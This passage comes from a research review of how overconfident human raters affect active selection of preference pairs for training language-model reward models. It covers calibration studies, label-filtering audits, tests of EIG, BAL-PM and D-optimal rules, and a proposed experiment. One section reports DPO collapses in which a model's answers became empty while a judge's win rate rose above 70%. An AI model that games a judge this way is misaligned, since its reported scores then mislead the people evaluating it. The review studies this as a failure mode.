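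Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who get no feedback should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar questions only if they consider the questions independent. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that the guidelines favour short answers, and this one rule decides 100 comparisons. The rater can reasonably report 80% on each comparison, but will get them all right or all wrong. For a learner, 100 confident labels can therefore contain much less evidence than 100 independent ones, even when the confidence is reasonable. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspect that the earlier findings of overconfidence are valid despite this possible dependence.

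### Confidence when people label data

*LOUC* (Solomon, Shraga and colleagues, 2023) recorded both confidence and accuracy in a labelling task, although the task was not a preference comparison. It asked 147 crowd workers and students whether two fields from different databases contained the same kind of information, and compared their answers with a reference built by experts. Each participant judged the same 30 pairs of fields, half of which matched.

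The researchers conclude that participants were underconfident on average, but this result depends on how they rescaled the answers. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (certainly not a match) to 100 (certainly a match), with 50 as neutral. The researchers rescaled these answers so that neutral is 0 and certainty in either direction is 1, then compared them with accuracy, which is about 0.5 for someone who guesses. A participant who is 75% sure and right 75% of the time therefore counts as underconfident by 25 points. The average rescaled confidence of 0.508 corresponds to an ordinary confidence of about 75%.

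Other figures in the study allow a rough correction. On fields that did not match, rescaled confidence was close to accuracy, which implies that participants were right about 51% of the time. They called 2,781 of the 4,410 pairs matches, so they must have been right on about 77% of the true matches. Their confidence was similar for matches and non-matches. On the ordinary scale, they were therefore well calibrated on true matches and overconfident by about 24 points on non-matches. Overall, they were overconfident by roughly 11 points.

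This estimate relies on a description of a graph, and small changes in the accuracy figures would alter it considerably. If accuracy on non-matches was 60% rather than 51%, overall overconfidence falls to about 2 points, though it is still 15 points on non-matches. The researchers had also removed participants who performed badly. With either figure, participants leaned towards answering "match", and their confidence did not indicate when this made them wrong. Raters who all prefer fluent answers could similarly be more overconfident on some comparisons than on others.

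*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which annotators' confidence was usually reliable, but warns that unskilled annotators tend to overrate themselves. This warning fits the study by Chung and colleagues, in which the weaker group of analysts seemed to become less accurate as their confidence rose, although there were too few data to be sure.

When a task has no right answer, researchers can still test whether raters' confidence predicts their agreement. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) asked people to separate neutral sentences from emotional ones and rate their own confidence. Raters' confidence was a rough guide to how much they disagreed, and they were more confident when the emotion seemed stronger. The researchers ask whether models trained to predict emotional intensity may be predicting confidence instead. Labels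 of preference strength could likewise mix strength with confidence.

### Do people repeat their strong preferences?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether strong preferences are more stable than weak ones. In each comparison, participants judged two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. A choice counted as repeated if the person preferred the same answer again, however strongly.

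| First choice | Repeated | Share | 95% interval | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% | 15% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% | 29% |

The intervals and error rates are calculated from the paper's counts. The error rates assume that each person has one true preference per pair and departs from it with the same probability e in both sessions, independently. The person then repeats a choice by being right twice or wrong twice, so

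P(repeat) = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting this equal to 0.739 gives e = 15% for "much better" labels, and setting it equal to 0.586 gives e = 29% for "slightly better" labels. At those rates, if two candidate rewards are equally likely and disagree about the pair, a "much better" label would provide 0.38 bits of information about which reward is right, about three times the 0.13 bits from a "slightly better" label.

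The sample is too small for this ratio to be reliable. The intervals correspond to error rates of 9–28% for strong choices and 15–50% for slight ones, where 50% is pure guessing. If both kinds of choice were equally stable, a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Since the 75 comparisons come from only ten people, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

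All 75 first choices favoured one answer, but the second choice could be a tie ("about the same"), which counted as a failure to repeat the first. Twelve choices in each group were not repeated. If half of these were ties, leaving them out lowers the implied error rates to 8% and 15%.

The other assumptions can bias the estimates in either direction. People who remember their first choice will repeat its errors, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Someone whose preferences have changed over three days looks less reliable, although neither choice was a mistake. The researchers also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, and these may be easier to judge consistently than ordinary pairs.

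A reward model's accuracy could exceed 73.9%, although the paper describes its own model's 72.8% as approaching this figure. If raters err 15% of the time, a model that always predicted their true preferences would match 85% of their labels, because only the labels would contain errors.

### Why the HelpSteer3 audit found nearly perfect agreement

A much larger test seems to support strength labels far more clearly. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset to check whether strong judgements from some raters predict what another rater will choose. For each pair of answers, they hid one rater's label, kept the case only if all the remaining raters preferred the same answer, and checked whether the hidden rater preferred it too. Strength runs from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much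 better").

| Average strength of the other raters | Hidden labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle, between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| High, 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

In these figures, other people's choices appear to predict a rater's choice much better than the rater's own choice from three days earlier, mostly because Wang and colleagues had already filtered the labels. Their filter kept only the three closest labels per pair, all within two points of each other. The scale has the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the sign shows which answer the rater preferred. Two labels with opposite signs can both remain only if they are −1 and 1, because −1 and 2 are already three points apart.

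In the filtered data, the three labels for a comparison can therefore disagree only if all three are "slightly better". Any stronger label must agree with the other two, so the filter guaranteed the audit's 100% agreement in the middle and high rows.

The number of tests confirms this. A pair with three agreeing labels gives three tests, which all succeed. When the labels split two to one, there is only one test, which hides the dissenting label and always fails. The 7,165 tests came from 2,467 pairs, so 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 were split. Those 118 failures, out of 3,236 tests at low strength, account for all of the 3.65% disagreement there.

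Even random labels could pass this audit. Suppose five raters each toss a coin to choose an answer and always mark it "better" or "much better". At least three will choose the same answer, and the filter will keep three of those labels and discard any that disagree. The audit would then show 100% agreement at middle and high strength, although each rater was wrong half the time.

An earlier dataset from the same company indicates how much such a filter changes agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level, 1 when raters agree perfectly, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs whose labels were widely spread, and to 0.878 after they also removed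 pairs whose average label was close to zero.

Ties also help explain why the two studies differ. Participants in the three-day test could change a preference to "about the same", but HelpSteer3 raters had to prefer one answer unless they rejected both as invalid. Unlike the three-day test, the audit also excluded every case in which the remaining raters disagreed.

Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures do not imply universal agreement, and that the audit tests whether strength labels are informative, not whether they are calibrated. The filter weakens even the evidence that they are informative, because it made strong disagreement impossible in the data. The original labels may well agree more often when they are strong, but the audit cannot establish this. A useful repeat would start from all three to five labels for each pair, including the pairs that the filter dropped.

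### Strong preferences on both sides

Strong disagreement is common when researchers keep every label. Zhang and colleagues found that some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These pairs make up more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and over 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Their version of HelpSteer2 includes the high-disagreement pairs that the original release left out.

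Many of these raters have probably made no mistake, because two people can be certain that they prefer answers of different lengths and both be right about their own taste. Among the diverging pairs that the researchers coded by hand, differences in length or detail played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2. Layout played a part in 20% and 32%, respectively.

Repeated choices help separate taste from error. Suppose that 70% of raters truly prefer answer A, 30% truly prefer B, and everyone chooses against their own preference 15% of the time. A rater who sees the pair twice will give different answers about 26% of the time. Two different raters will disagree about 46% of the time. If everyone had the same taste, the second figure would also be 26%, so the remaining 20 points come from differences in taste. Neither the three-day test nor Zhang and colleagues' data provides both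 figures for the same pairs, which this calculation requires.

Disagreement best fits overconfidence when a rater misses a factual mistake. Mistakes in the answers contributed to disagreement on 14% of the diverging pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, or about 6% of all pairs in each. This figure is rough because the hand-coded samples were small. It also excludes pairs on which every rater missed the same mistake, since those pairs show no disagreement.

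### Sorting labels and setting error rates

The evidence for sorting labels by confidence is stronger than the evidence for using the stated confidence figures themselves. Accuracy rose with confidence across the quiz experiments, and the three-day test gives weak evidence of a similar pattern for preference strength. Sorting can still fail within a single task when raters share a habit that their confidence does not reflect, as seems to have happened with the database fields.

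Language models' confidence is also informative but miscalibrated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models tested on the MMMU-Pro benchmark were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 points for the best-calibrated model and reached almost 60 points for others. The researchers therefore use confidence only to sort answers into groups, and check a sample from each group to estimate that group's accuracy.

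The studies of preference strength in comparisons of language-model answers do not measure raters' calibration, because "much better" is not a probability and so gives no stated error rate to compare with the true one. A learner that calculates EIG must therefore assume an error rate. If it assumes 5% for "much better" and the three-day estimate of 15% is right, it calculates an EIG of 0.71 bits for a label that provides 0.38.

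The learner also has to choose a pair before any rater has seen it, so it can only predict how confident the rater will be, as Chung and colleagues did from similar emails. This prediction adds its own errors to those in the rater's confidence.

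## Tests of active selection for language-model reward models

In tests on language-model preferences, the benefit of active selection ranges from a tenfold reduction in the labels needed to none. The tests differ in who supplies the labels. Some reuse choices that people made for an earlier project, while others use a reward model or a judge (a language model that rates answers in place of a person). The tests also differ in whether the labels are used to train a reward model or to fine-tune a language model, and the best pairs for one may not be the best for the other.

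### Tests on stored human labels

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested active selection on comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected for its summarisation project. Their learner could reveal 4,096 of 92,858 stored labels. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that the selection method scored highest. They tried uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and Thompson sampling, which follows the reward estimates of one randomly chosen ensemble member. None of the three methods produced a reward model that predicted held-out choices significantly better than one trained on randomly selected comparisons.

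They suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because raters' randomness varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty that a label could remove. Ensemble disagreement should have avoided this problem. To find out why it didn't, they trained a reward model on all the data and used it to generate labels with known probabilities. The ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with its actual error. All the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, so they may have been too similar for their disagreement to be useful.

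Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same data and blamed redundancy as well as poor uncertainty estimates. A learner that picks a whole batch by expected information gain (EIG) scores each pair as if it were the only one, so it can fill the batch with near-copies. If a batch contains the divisive pair from the earlier example twice, the first label provides 0.53 bits and the second only 0.21, but the learner scores both at 0.53. In their tests, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by EIG were distinct.

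BAL-PM adds a bonus to the EIG for prompts unlike those already chosen. It matched random selection with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were not in the training data. EIG without the bonus helped on the news summaries but did no better than random selection on Reddit. Larger base models did not change the Reddit results much. With 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, EIG alone still needed as many labels as random selection, while BAL-PM needed 31% to 33% fewer.

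Redundancy explains less of Gleave and Irving's result, because they chose each pair from a fresh random draw of 16, which makes near-copies rare. A more likely cause is an ensemble with too little variety. The main comparisons in Shen and colleagues (2025) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) leave out BAL-PM, so they don't show whether it would keep its lead against newer rules.

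Zhou and Biyik worked on the other weakness of EIG, the amount of computation needed to obtain a varied sample of reward models. They tested their method, PreferenceEKF, on 12 simulated robot-control tasks with 60 questions each. A program drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula using the true reward. Of the three selection rules, only EIG matched or beat random selection with all five ways of estimating uncertainty.

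That success depended on simulated labels. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the choices well. The paper attributes this to differences in preference between workers, which the method's single Gaussian cannot represent. The standard reward model had two layers of 64 units, and the paper says it is unclear whether the method will work with a reward model the size of a language model.

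### Fisher information and near-ties

Shen and colleagues took their labels from existing open-source reward models, which they called "golden" and treated as ground truth. They compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of D-optimal design, the rule based on Fisher information, ranked unseen answers most accurately and varied least between runs. The versions differ in whether they count information from earlier labels. The paper shows the advantage in learning curves but gives no number for labels saved.

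Both versions did better with small batches and frequent retraining. All the methods also learned faster when they could compare answers to different prompts, and uncertainty sampling improved most. This finding about different prompts may not hold for human raters. A golden reward model scores every answer on one scale, so it can compare a poem with a tax explanation as easily as two poems. A person may find the poem and the tax explanation much harder to compare, and the test would not include the extra errors.

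*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims instead to predict the correct winner of every pair in the pool. Its practical rule computes a confidence interval for each reward gap and selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. An interval from −0.5 to 2 would have to shrink by 0.5 and one from −0.8 to 1 by 0.8, so the learner asks about the second pair, although the first has the wider interval.

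The paper illustrates the advantage with a pool in which each pair tests a separate feature and all the gaps are 1 except one, which is much smaller. With 15 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, a rule that always selects the pair with the widest interval needs a number of labels proportional to 15/0.1², or 1,500, because it spreads labels evenly and keeps selecting pairs that are already settled. The new rule needs a number proportional to 15 + 1/0.1², or 115.

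On stored human labels from Anthropic's dataset, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the rule predicted held-out choices better than those trained using five alternatives, including random selection, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The researchers also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers, which two larger reward models then scored. The rule scored highest on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over some other methods, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model with 2 billion parameters, so the test does not cover reward models whose features change during training.

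### Large gaps and simulated raters

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested rules for choosing pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality. Thirty language models answered the prompts, a rule picked two answers to each, and a judge scored both from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The study used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

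| Rule | Answers it pairs | Reward-model gain | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The two whose predicted outcome is most uncertain | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| DTS | Two that may each be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large model and one from a small model | 0.100 | 0.137 |

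Gains are measured against the starting model, using the RewardBench 2 test for reward models and the average of four benchmarks for fine-tuning. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 on the benchmark average as noise. By this standard, InfoMax, the closest of these rules to EIG, did no better than random selection for the reward model and worse for fine-tuning.

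DeltaQwen collects no labels and assumes that the larger model gave the better answer. It still produced the best fine-tuned model, so the contrast between the two answers, rather than information in the label, provides much of the benefit for fine-tuning. EIG does not count this benefit, because a label adds to EIG only to the extent that the learner cannot predict it. DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection for training the reward model, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

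The savings in labels also depended on what the labels were used for. For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the complete dataset without active selection.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion. The tenfold saving cannot be attributed to selection alone, because their method also updates the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 labels, while the conventional baseline collects all its labels before training either model.

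The raters in this study were also simulated. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both answers, and a program then sampled a choice using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner used the same formula, so it correctly assumed how rater errors depend on the reward gap.

### How often random selection wins

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection during DPO on four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5, ranging from DeBERTa, a deliberately weak reward model, to the full GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer after DPO to its answer before.

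Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection. Across the paper's 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between the three runs of each combination. With the GPT-5 judges, random selection was ahead in all six combinations, by as much as 85% to 66% for one model. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and about 9 seconds with random selection.

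The clearest benefit of active selection was preventing some collapses, in which a model lost general ability while learning to score well with the judge. On the harmlessness task with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points under random selection and rose by 0.1 under active selection. The standard deviation under random selection was 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run and two runs that did not collapse would produce. With DeBERTa as judge, Gemma-2B lost 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection.

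This protection is unreliable even for Gemma-2B, which lost more than 9 points on average under both methods on the general instructions with the Skywork judge. The pattern is also unstable for Llama-3.2-3B. With DeBERTa as judge, its large loss came under random selection on the harmlessness task (11.5 points) but under active selection on the general instructions (9.4 points). Each combination was run only three times, so a single collapsed run can determine the result of such a comparison.

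Collapses also make the win rate hard to trust. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the judge's win rate had risen above 70%.

The study does not test EIG. Its rule first chose the prompts on which the language model's answers had the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest reward margin according to the model. High entropy means that the model could answer in many ways, which gives little information about what raters prefer. A large margin usually means that the model is already fairly sure which answer will win. If it predicts a gap of 4, it gives the favoured answer a 98% chance of winning, so the label's entropy is 0.13 bits and the EIG cannot be higher.

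The result is evidence against one active rule in DPO with small models. The researchers acknowledge both limits and suggest that selection might help even less with stronger models. The result also agrees with *ActiveUltraFeedback* in one respect: when the pool already contains varied answers, random selection supplies that variety with almost no effort. An active rule then has to provide enough extra information to make up for any variety it loses.

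### Near-ties or moderate gaps

Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate reward gaps, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends near-ties. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the two studies were designed to estimate.

D-optimal design aims to estimate all the reward's weights precisely. For two answers that differ in a single feature, with β = 1 and a reward gap of g, the Fisher information is proportional to g²p(1 − p). It peaks at a gap of 2.4, where raters err 8% of the time, and is about 7.5 times as high there as at a gap of 0.5 and 5 times as high as at a gap of 6.

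If the goal is only to identify the winner of each pair, a few labels are enough at a gap of 2.4. Additional labels are more useful on pairs whose winner is still in doubt, which are mostly near-ties. But choosing the wrong answer in a near-tie loses almost no reward, so this goal makes more sense for producing a complete ranking than for finding a good answer.

Fine-tuning adds a third goal, which is to improve the language model itself. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose questions about the reward differences that matter most for this goal, whatever their size. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, compare the answer that looks best with a rival chosen partly for its strength and partly for how uncertain the outcome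 is. On a numerical test problem, weighting the two criteria equally required the fewest questions.

| Study | Pairs it favours | Goal | Source of labels | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Near-ties whose winner is in doubt | Correct winner in every pair | Stored human choices | Better |
| Shen and colleagues | Moderate gaps, varied features | Precise weights | Golden reward models | Better |
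| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Large predicted gaps | Good reward and language models | Language-model judge | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompts, then large margins | Good language model | Reward models and GPT-5 judges | No consistent gain |

The near-tie and moderate-gap rules both rely on the Bradley–Terry formula for rater error. The formula already predicts that people err most on near-ties, so these errors harm neither rule as long as the formula gets their frequency right. If people err even more often than predicted, the near-tie rule is harmed more. Suppose the true error rate is 3 percentage points above the formula's prediction for every pair. At a gap of 0.2, the error rate rises from 45% to 48%, and the number of labels needed to identify the winner grows about sixfold. At a gap of 2, the error rate rises from 12% to 15%, and the number of labels needed grows by less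 than a fifth.

The hard–easy effect would make the difference larger, because error rates estimated from raters' confidence would be too low mainly on near-ties, which make up most of the comparisons the near-tie rule selects. The rule would then settle on a winner too early.

Moderate gaps give only partial protection, because among pairs whose features differ equally, D-optimal design also prefers the ones it predicts to be close. Both rules rely on predicted gaps, and early in training a pair predicted to be tied may have a clear winner that raters would easily recognise. The near-tie rule succeeded on Anthropic's stored choices, so it can tolerate the errors real raters make, at least in that dataset and with a linear reward model. Pure uncertainty sampling, which ignores the width of the interval, has a weaker record on human labels, both in that test and in Gleave and Irving's.

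Rules that select pairs with large reward gaps depend least on careful raters, since people rarely confuse a very good answer with a very bad one. But these rules seldom select pairs of strong answers where one contains a subtle mistake, so raters get few chances to correct a reward model that has missed the mistake.

### What these labels can show about overconfident people

Researchers use golden reward models and simulated raters to test whether a selection rule works under controlled conditions. Good results suggest a rough upper limit on how well the rule would work with people whose errors differ from those of the simulated raters.

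Judges are closer to people because they can make systematic mistakes. Of these studies, Oh and colleagues came closest to varying rater error, using judges that ranged from weak to strong. But they didn't vary the learner's assumptions about that error or record the judges' confidence. A judge's biases also affect all of its labels in the same direction, while people in a group will disagree about some labels.

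Gleave and Irving's negative result and BAL-PM's savings are the most relevant evidence for human raters because stored human choices contain real errors. Their main weakness is that the test set contains the same kinds of error as the training set. If 25% of test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is right about 90% of true preferences scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. A 10-point difference in true accuracy therefore appears as 5 points. If raters share a tendency to prefer fluent but mistaken answers, a model that learns this tendency scores higher on the test.

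Replaying old labels also can't show how selection affects the raters. The people who compared the Reddit summaries did not face a series of questions that an algorithm had picked as informative. If a learner gave them one near-tie after another, they might tire or become less sure of themselves.

In these tests, the learners fit the scale of the reward to the labels and do not take an error rate from raters' confidence. The fitted scale can therefore compensate for a general overestimate of reliability, as in the earlier calculation with a free scale. The tests are thus a poor guide to designs that fix the scale and set the error rate by hand.

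A first test could reuse the Reddit data. Gleave and Irving used only the raters' choices, not their nine-point confidence ratings, and so did Melo and colleagues. Someone could rerun the selection with error rates derived from those ratings, and check whether EIG then selects the pairs on which raters were confident but disagreed with the researchers' own labels.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines EIG, raters whose overconfidence has been measured, and a language-model reward model. Such an experiment would need questions with checkable answers, such as short programs, calculations or summaries with planted factual errors. Half of the pairs could contain a fluently written mistake and the other half an obvious one. Researchers could then count rater errors and would know in advance which pairs are likely to make raters overconfident.

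The experiment should recruit ordinary labellers, not researchers. Each would first judge the same 200 pairs and state a confidence from 50% to 100% in each choice. If a rater's true error rate is 25%, 200 pairs give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to detect overconfidence of 10 points or more in that rater. These pairs must include many responses that are fluent but wrong, because a random sample would contain too few of the pairs that may later be chosen by expected information gain. Researchers would then randomly assign raters to conditions, balancing the groups for accuracy and overconfidence.

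*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose the rater as well as the comparison. The first version of this experiment should leave out rater selection, because sending hard pairs to better raters would hide the effect of assuming the wrong error rate.

**Error rates.** The main manipulation would change what the learner assumes and leave the people alone. One learner would use the error rates from the audit, set separately for each type of pair. Another would use the rates implied by raters' stated confidence. Crossing these for choosing and for updating separates the two harms:

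| Condition | Error rate for choosing pairs | Error rate for updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (random selection) | Audited |
| 2 | None (random selection) | From confidence |
| 3 | Audited | Audited |
| 4 | From confidence | Audited |
| 5 | Audited | From confidence |
| 6 | From confidence | From confidence |

The learner must have a fixed reward scale, for example through a fixed prior on the last layer's weights, so that rescaling cannot cancel the manipulation. All conditions should also use the same limit on near-copies in a batch, because redundancy could otherwise make EIG perform worse for reasons unrelated to rater error.

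A second manipulation could try to reduce overconfidence by telling half of the raters, after each practice question, whether they were right. The other half would get the same practice without feedback. If feedback lowers confidence but leaves accuracy unchanged, the researchers can compare overconfident raters with better-calibrated ones. If accuracy changes too, they cannot separate the effect of better calibration from the effect of the change in accuracy.

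**Outcomes.** The main outcome would be the reward model's accuracy on new pairs, judged against the checkable facts and not against other raters' choices, after a fixed number of labels. Further measures would be:

- the number of labels needed to reach the final accuracy of random selection,
- the rater error rate on the pairs each learner selected,
- the forecast information gain compared with the actual improvement in predicting the correct answers,
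- the reward model's calibration,
- the factual accuracy of the best answer it picks from a set.

Each complete training run, with its own group of raters, counts as one independent observation because labels within a run affect each other. Running all six conditions live, with ten runs per condition and 1,000 labels per run, would require 60,000 labels, or 5,000 hours of rater time at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume.

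A two-stage design would cost half as much. In the first stage, five people would label each of 3,000 pairs, and the researchers would replay those 15,000 labels under all six conditions with many random starts. In the second, they would run conditions 1, 3 and 6 live with new raters, with ten runs of 500 labels per condition, for another 15,000 labels. The replay would compare the conditions precisely, and the live stage would show whether people answer differently when the algorithm selects their questions.

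If condition 4 does worse than condition 3, overconfidence is leading the learner to choose the wrong questions. If condition 5 does worse than condition 3, overconfidence is distorting how the learner uses the answers. If condition 6 does worse than condition 2, a designer who has only raters' stated confidence would do better to choose pairs at random. If conditions 3 to 6 all match condition 1, EIG offers little benefit on that pool, however accurate the assumed error rate.

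## Ways to correct for overconfident raters

The most direct remedy is to test raters on comparisons whose answers the designer already knows, then use their measured accuracy in place of their stated confidence. The designer can also estimate a parameter for each rater, pay for second opinions, use less of what raters report, or change the formula for rater error.

### Recalibrating confidence on comparisons with known answers

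Suppose a rater reports 90% confidence on each of 100 comparisons with known answers and gets 70 right. The learner then treats "90% sure" as a 30% error rate instead of 10%. If two candidate rewards are equally likely and disagree about a pair, this correction lowers the calculated EIG from 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits to 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits. A learner that updates using the 10% error rate loses 0.10 bits per answer on average, while one that uses 30% gains 0.12 bits.

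The correction can also change which pair the learner selects. If the same rater reports 80% confidence on another kind of pair and is right 80% of the time, an answer about one of those pairs provides 0.28 bits. After recalibration, the learner switches from the "90%" pairs to the "80%" pairs.

With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for this rater's accuracy still runs from about 61% to 79%, so the true gain could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.26 bits. The test also covers only one level of confidence. Temperature scaling needs less data because it fits only one number, T, and divides the log-odds of every report by it. Turning 90% into 70% takes a T of 2.6, which also turns 75% into 60% and 99% into 85%. But the raters in the earlier example would need a T of 2.7 on hard questions and 0.8 on easy ones, so a single T can't correct the hard–easy effect.

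The evidence for this remedy is indirect because it comes from labels that combine several people's answers. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets labelled by people. Treating the share of votes as a probability gave underconfident labels. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together, gave overconfident ones.

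The first result makes sense because, if thousands of raters are each independently right 70% of the time, the winning answer gets about 70% of the votes but is almost certainly correct. Dawid–Skene accounts for this by multiplying the likelihoods of the votes, but it assumes that raters err independently, so it would treat a mistake they all share as strong evidence for the wrong answer.

Temperature scaling on items with known answers reduced the average calibration error of vote shares from 12.0% to 10.6%. Averaging the vote shares with Dawid–Skene's probabilities before scaling reduced it to 8.5%, so most of the miscalibration remained even with known answers.

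A learner has to choose a pair before any rater has stated a confidence in it. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) give labellers items with known answers and fit a logistic regression that predicts the chance of a wrong label from the labeller's overall accuracy and the classifier's uncertainty about the item. The learner can calculate both before it sends the item out.

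They tried this on music clips that 44 online workers had sorted into genres. From 589 labels with known answers, they estimated the workers' average accuracy at 73.1%, compared with 73.3% over all the labels. The estimates for individual workers are less certain because each worker supplied about 13 of those labels on average, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points for a worker of average accuracy.

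Known answers can't help with questions of pure taste. As in the earlier audit example, the test should also include some pairs that the learner ranks highly.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

If the learner has a separate rationality coefficient β for each rater, it can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues draw a pair at random and calculate how accurate the learner's beliefs about the reward should be after each available rater's answer. The learner then asks the rater with the highest expected accuracy by this measure. This is often not the most reliable rater because, as noted earlier, random errors carry information about the size of a reward gap.

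The next table shows the EIG of one answer from each of two raters. In the first row, the learner has not determined which of two responses is better. In the second, it has determined which is better but not by how much. Each row has two equally likely possibilities.

| Possible reward gaps | Rater with β = 2 | Rater with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.16 bits | 0.94 bits |
| +0.5 or +2 | 0.11 bits | 0.003 bits |

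In the second row, the rater with a β of 10 almost never errs at either gap. The rater with a β of 2 errs 27% of the time at the smaller gap and 2% at the larger, so an error is strong evidence that the gap is small.

Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, using 21 simulated raters with β between 0 and 4. The reward depended on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant suited vegans. Over 100 questions, choosing the rater this way gave more accurate beliefs than always asking the most reliable rater, asking one at random, or asking one with a β of 1. The learner mostly chose reliable raters at first, to find out which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later, to find out by how much.

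The learner knew every rater's β in these simulations, but overconfidence could lead a designer to set β wrongly. Suppose a rater's confident manner leads the designer to assume a β of 4 when the true value is 2. At a gap of 0.5 the rater errs 27% of the time, which a learner that assumes a β of 4 would attribute to a gap of 0.25. If this were the only rater, the mistake would only rescale the reward. With other raters in the pool, it would make the pairs this rater judged appear closer than they are. Instead of relying on a rater's manner, a designer could fit β to known comparisons, as Ghosal and colleagues did. The simulated raters also made only random errors and shared one reward function. When raters consistently prefer fluent mistakes, their error rate does not indicate the size of the gap.

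When raters give scores instead of choices, some of the differences between them come from how they use the scale. *PEBS* models a rater's score as a·r + b, where r is the reward model's output. The offset b is higher for people who give generous scores, and the slope a is higher for people who spread their scores widely. The method first fits a line to each rater's scores, then moves its slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

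ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of the estimate. Suppose τ² is 1, and V is 4 after five ratings. The rater's own slope then gets a weight of 0.2. After 20 ratings V falls to 1 and the weight rises to 0.5.

On PRISM, a dataset in which people score language-model answers from 0 to 100, using a single line to predict 1,394 people's scores gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7 points, and the weighted version reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than with the single line. The weighted version starts to help at about five ratings per person, whereas separate lines need about 20. With about three ratings per person, the weighted version does worse than a single line.

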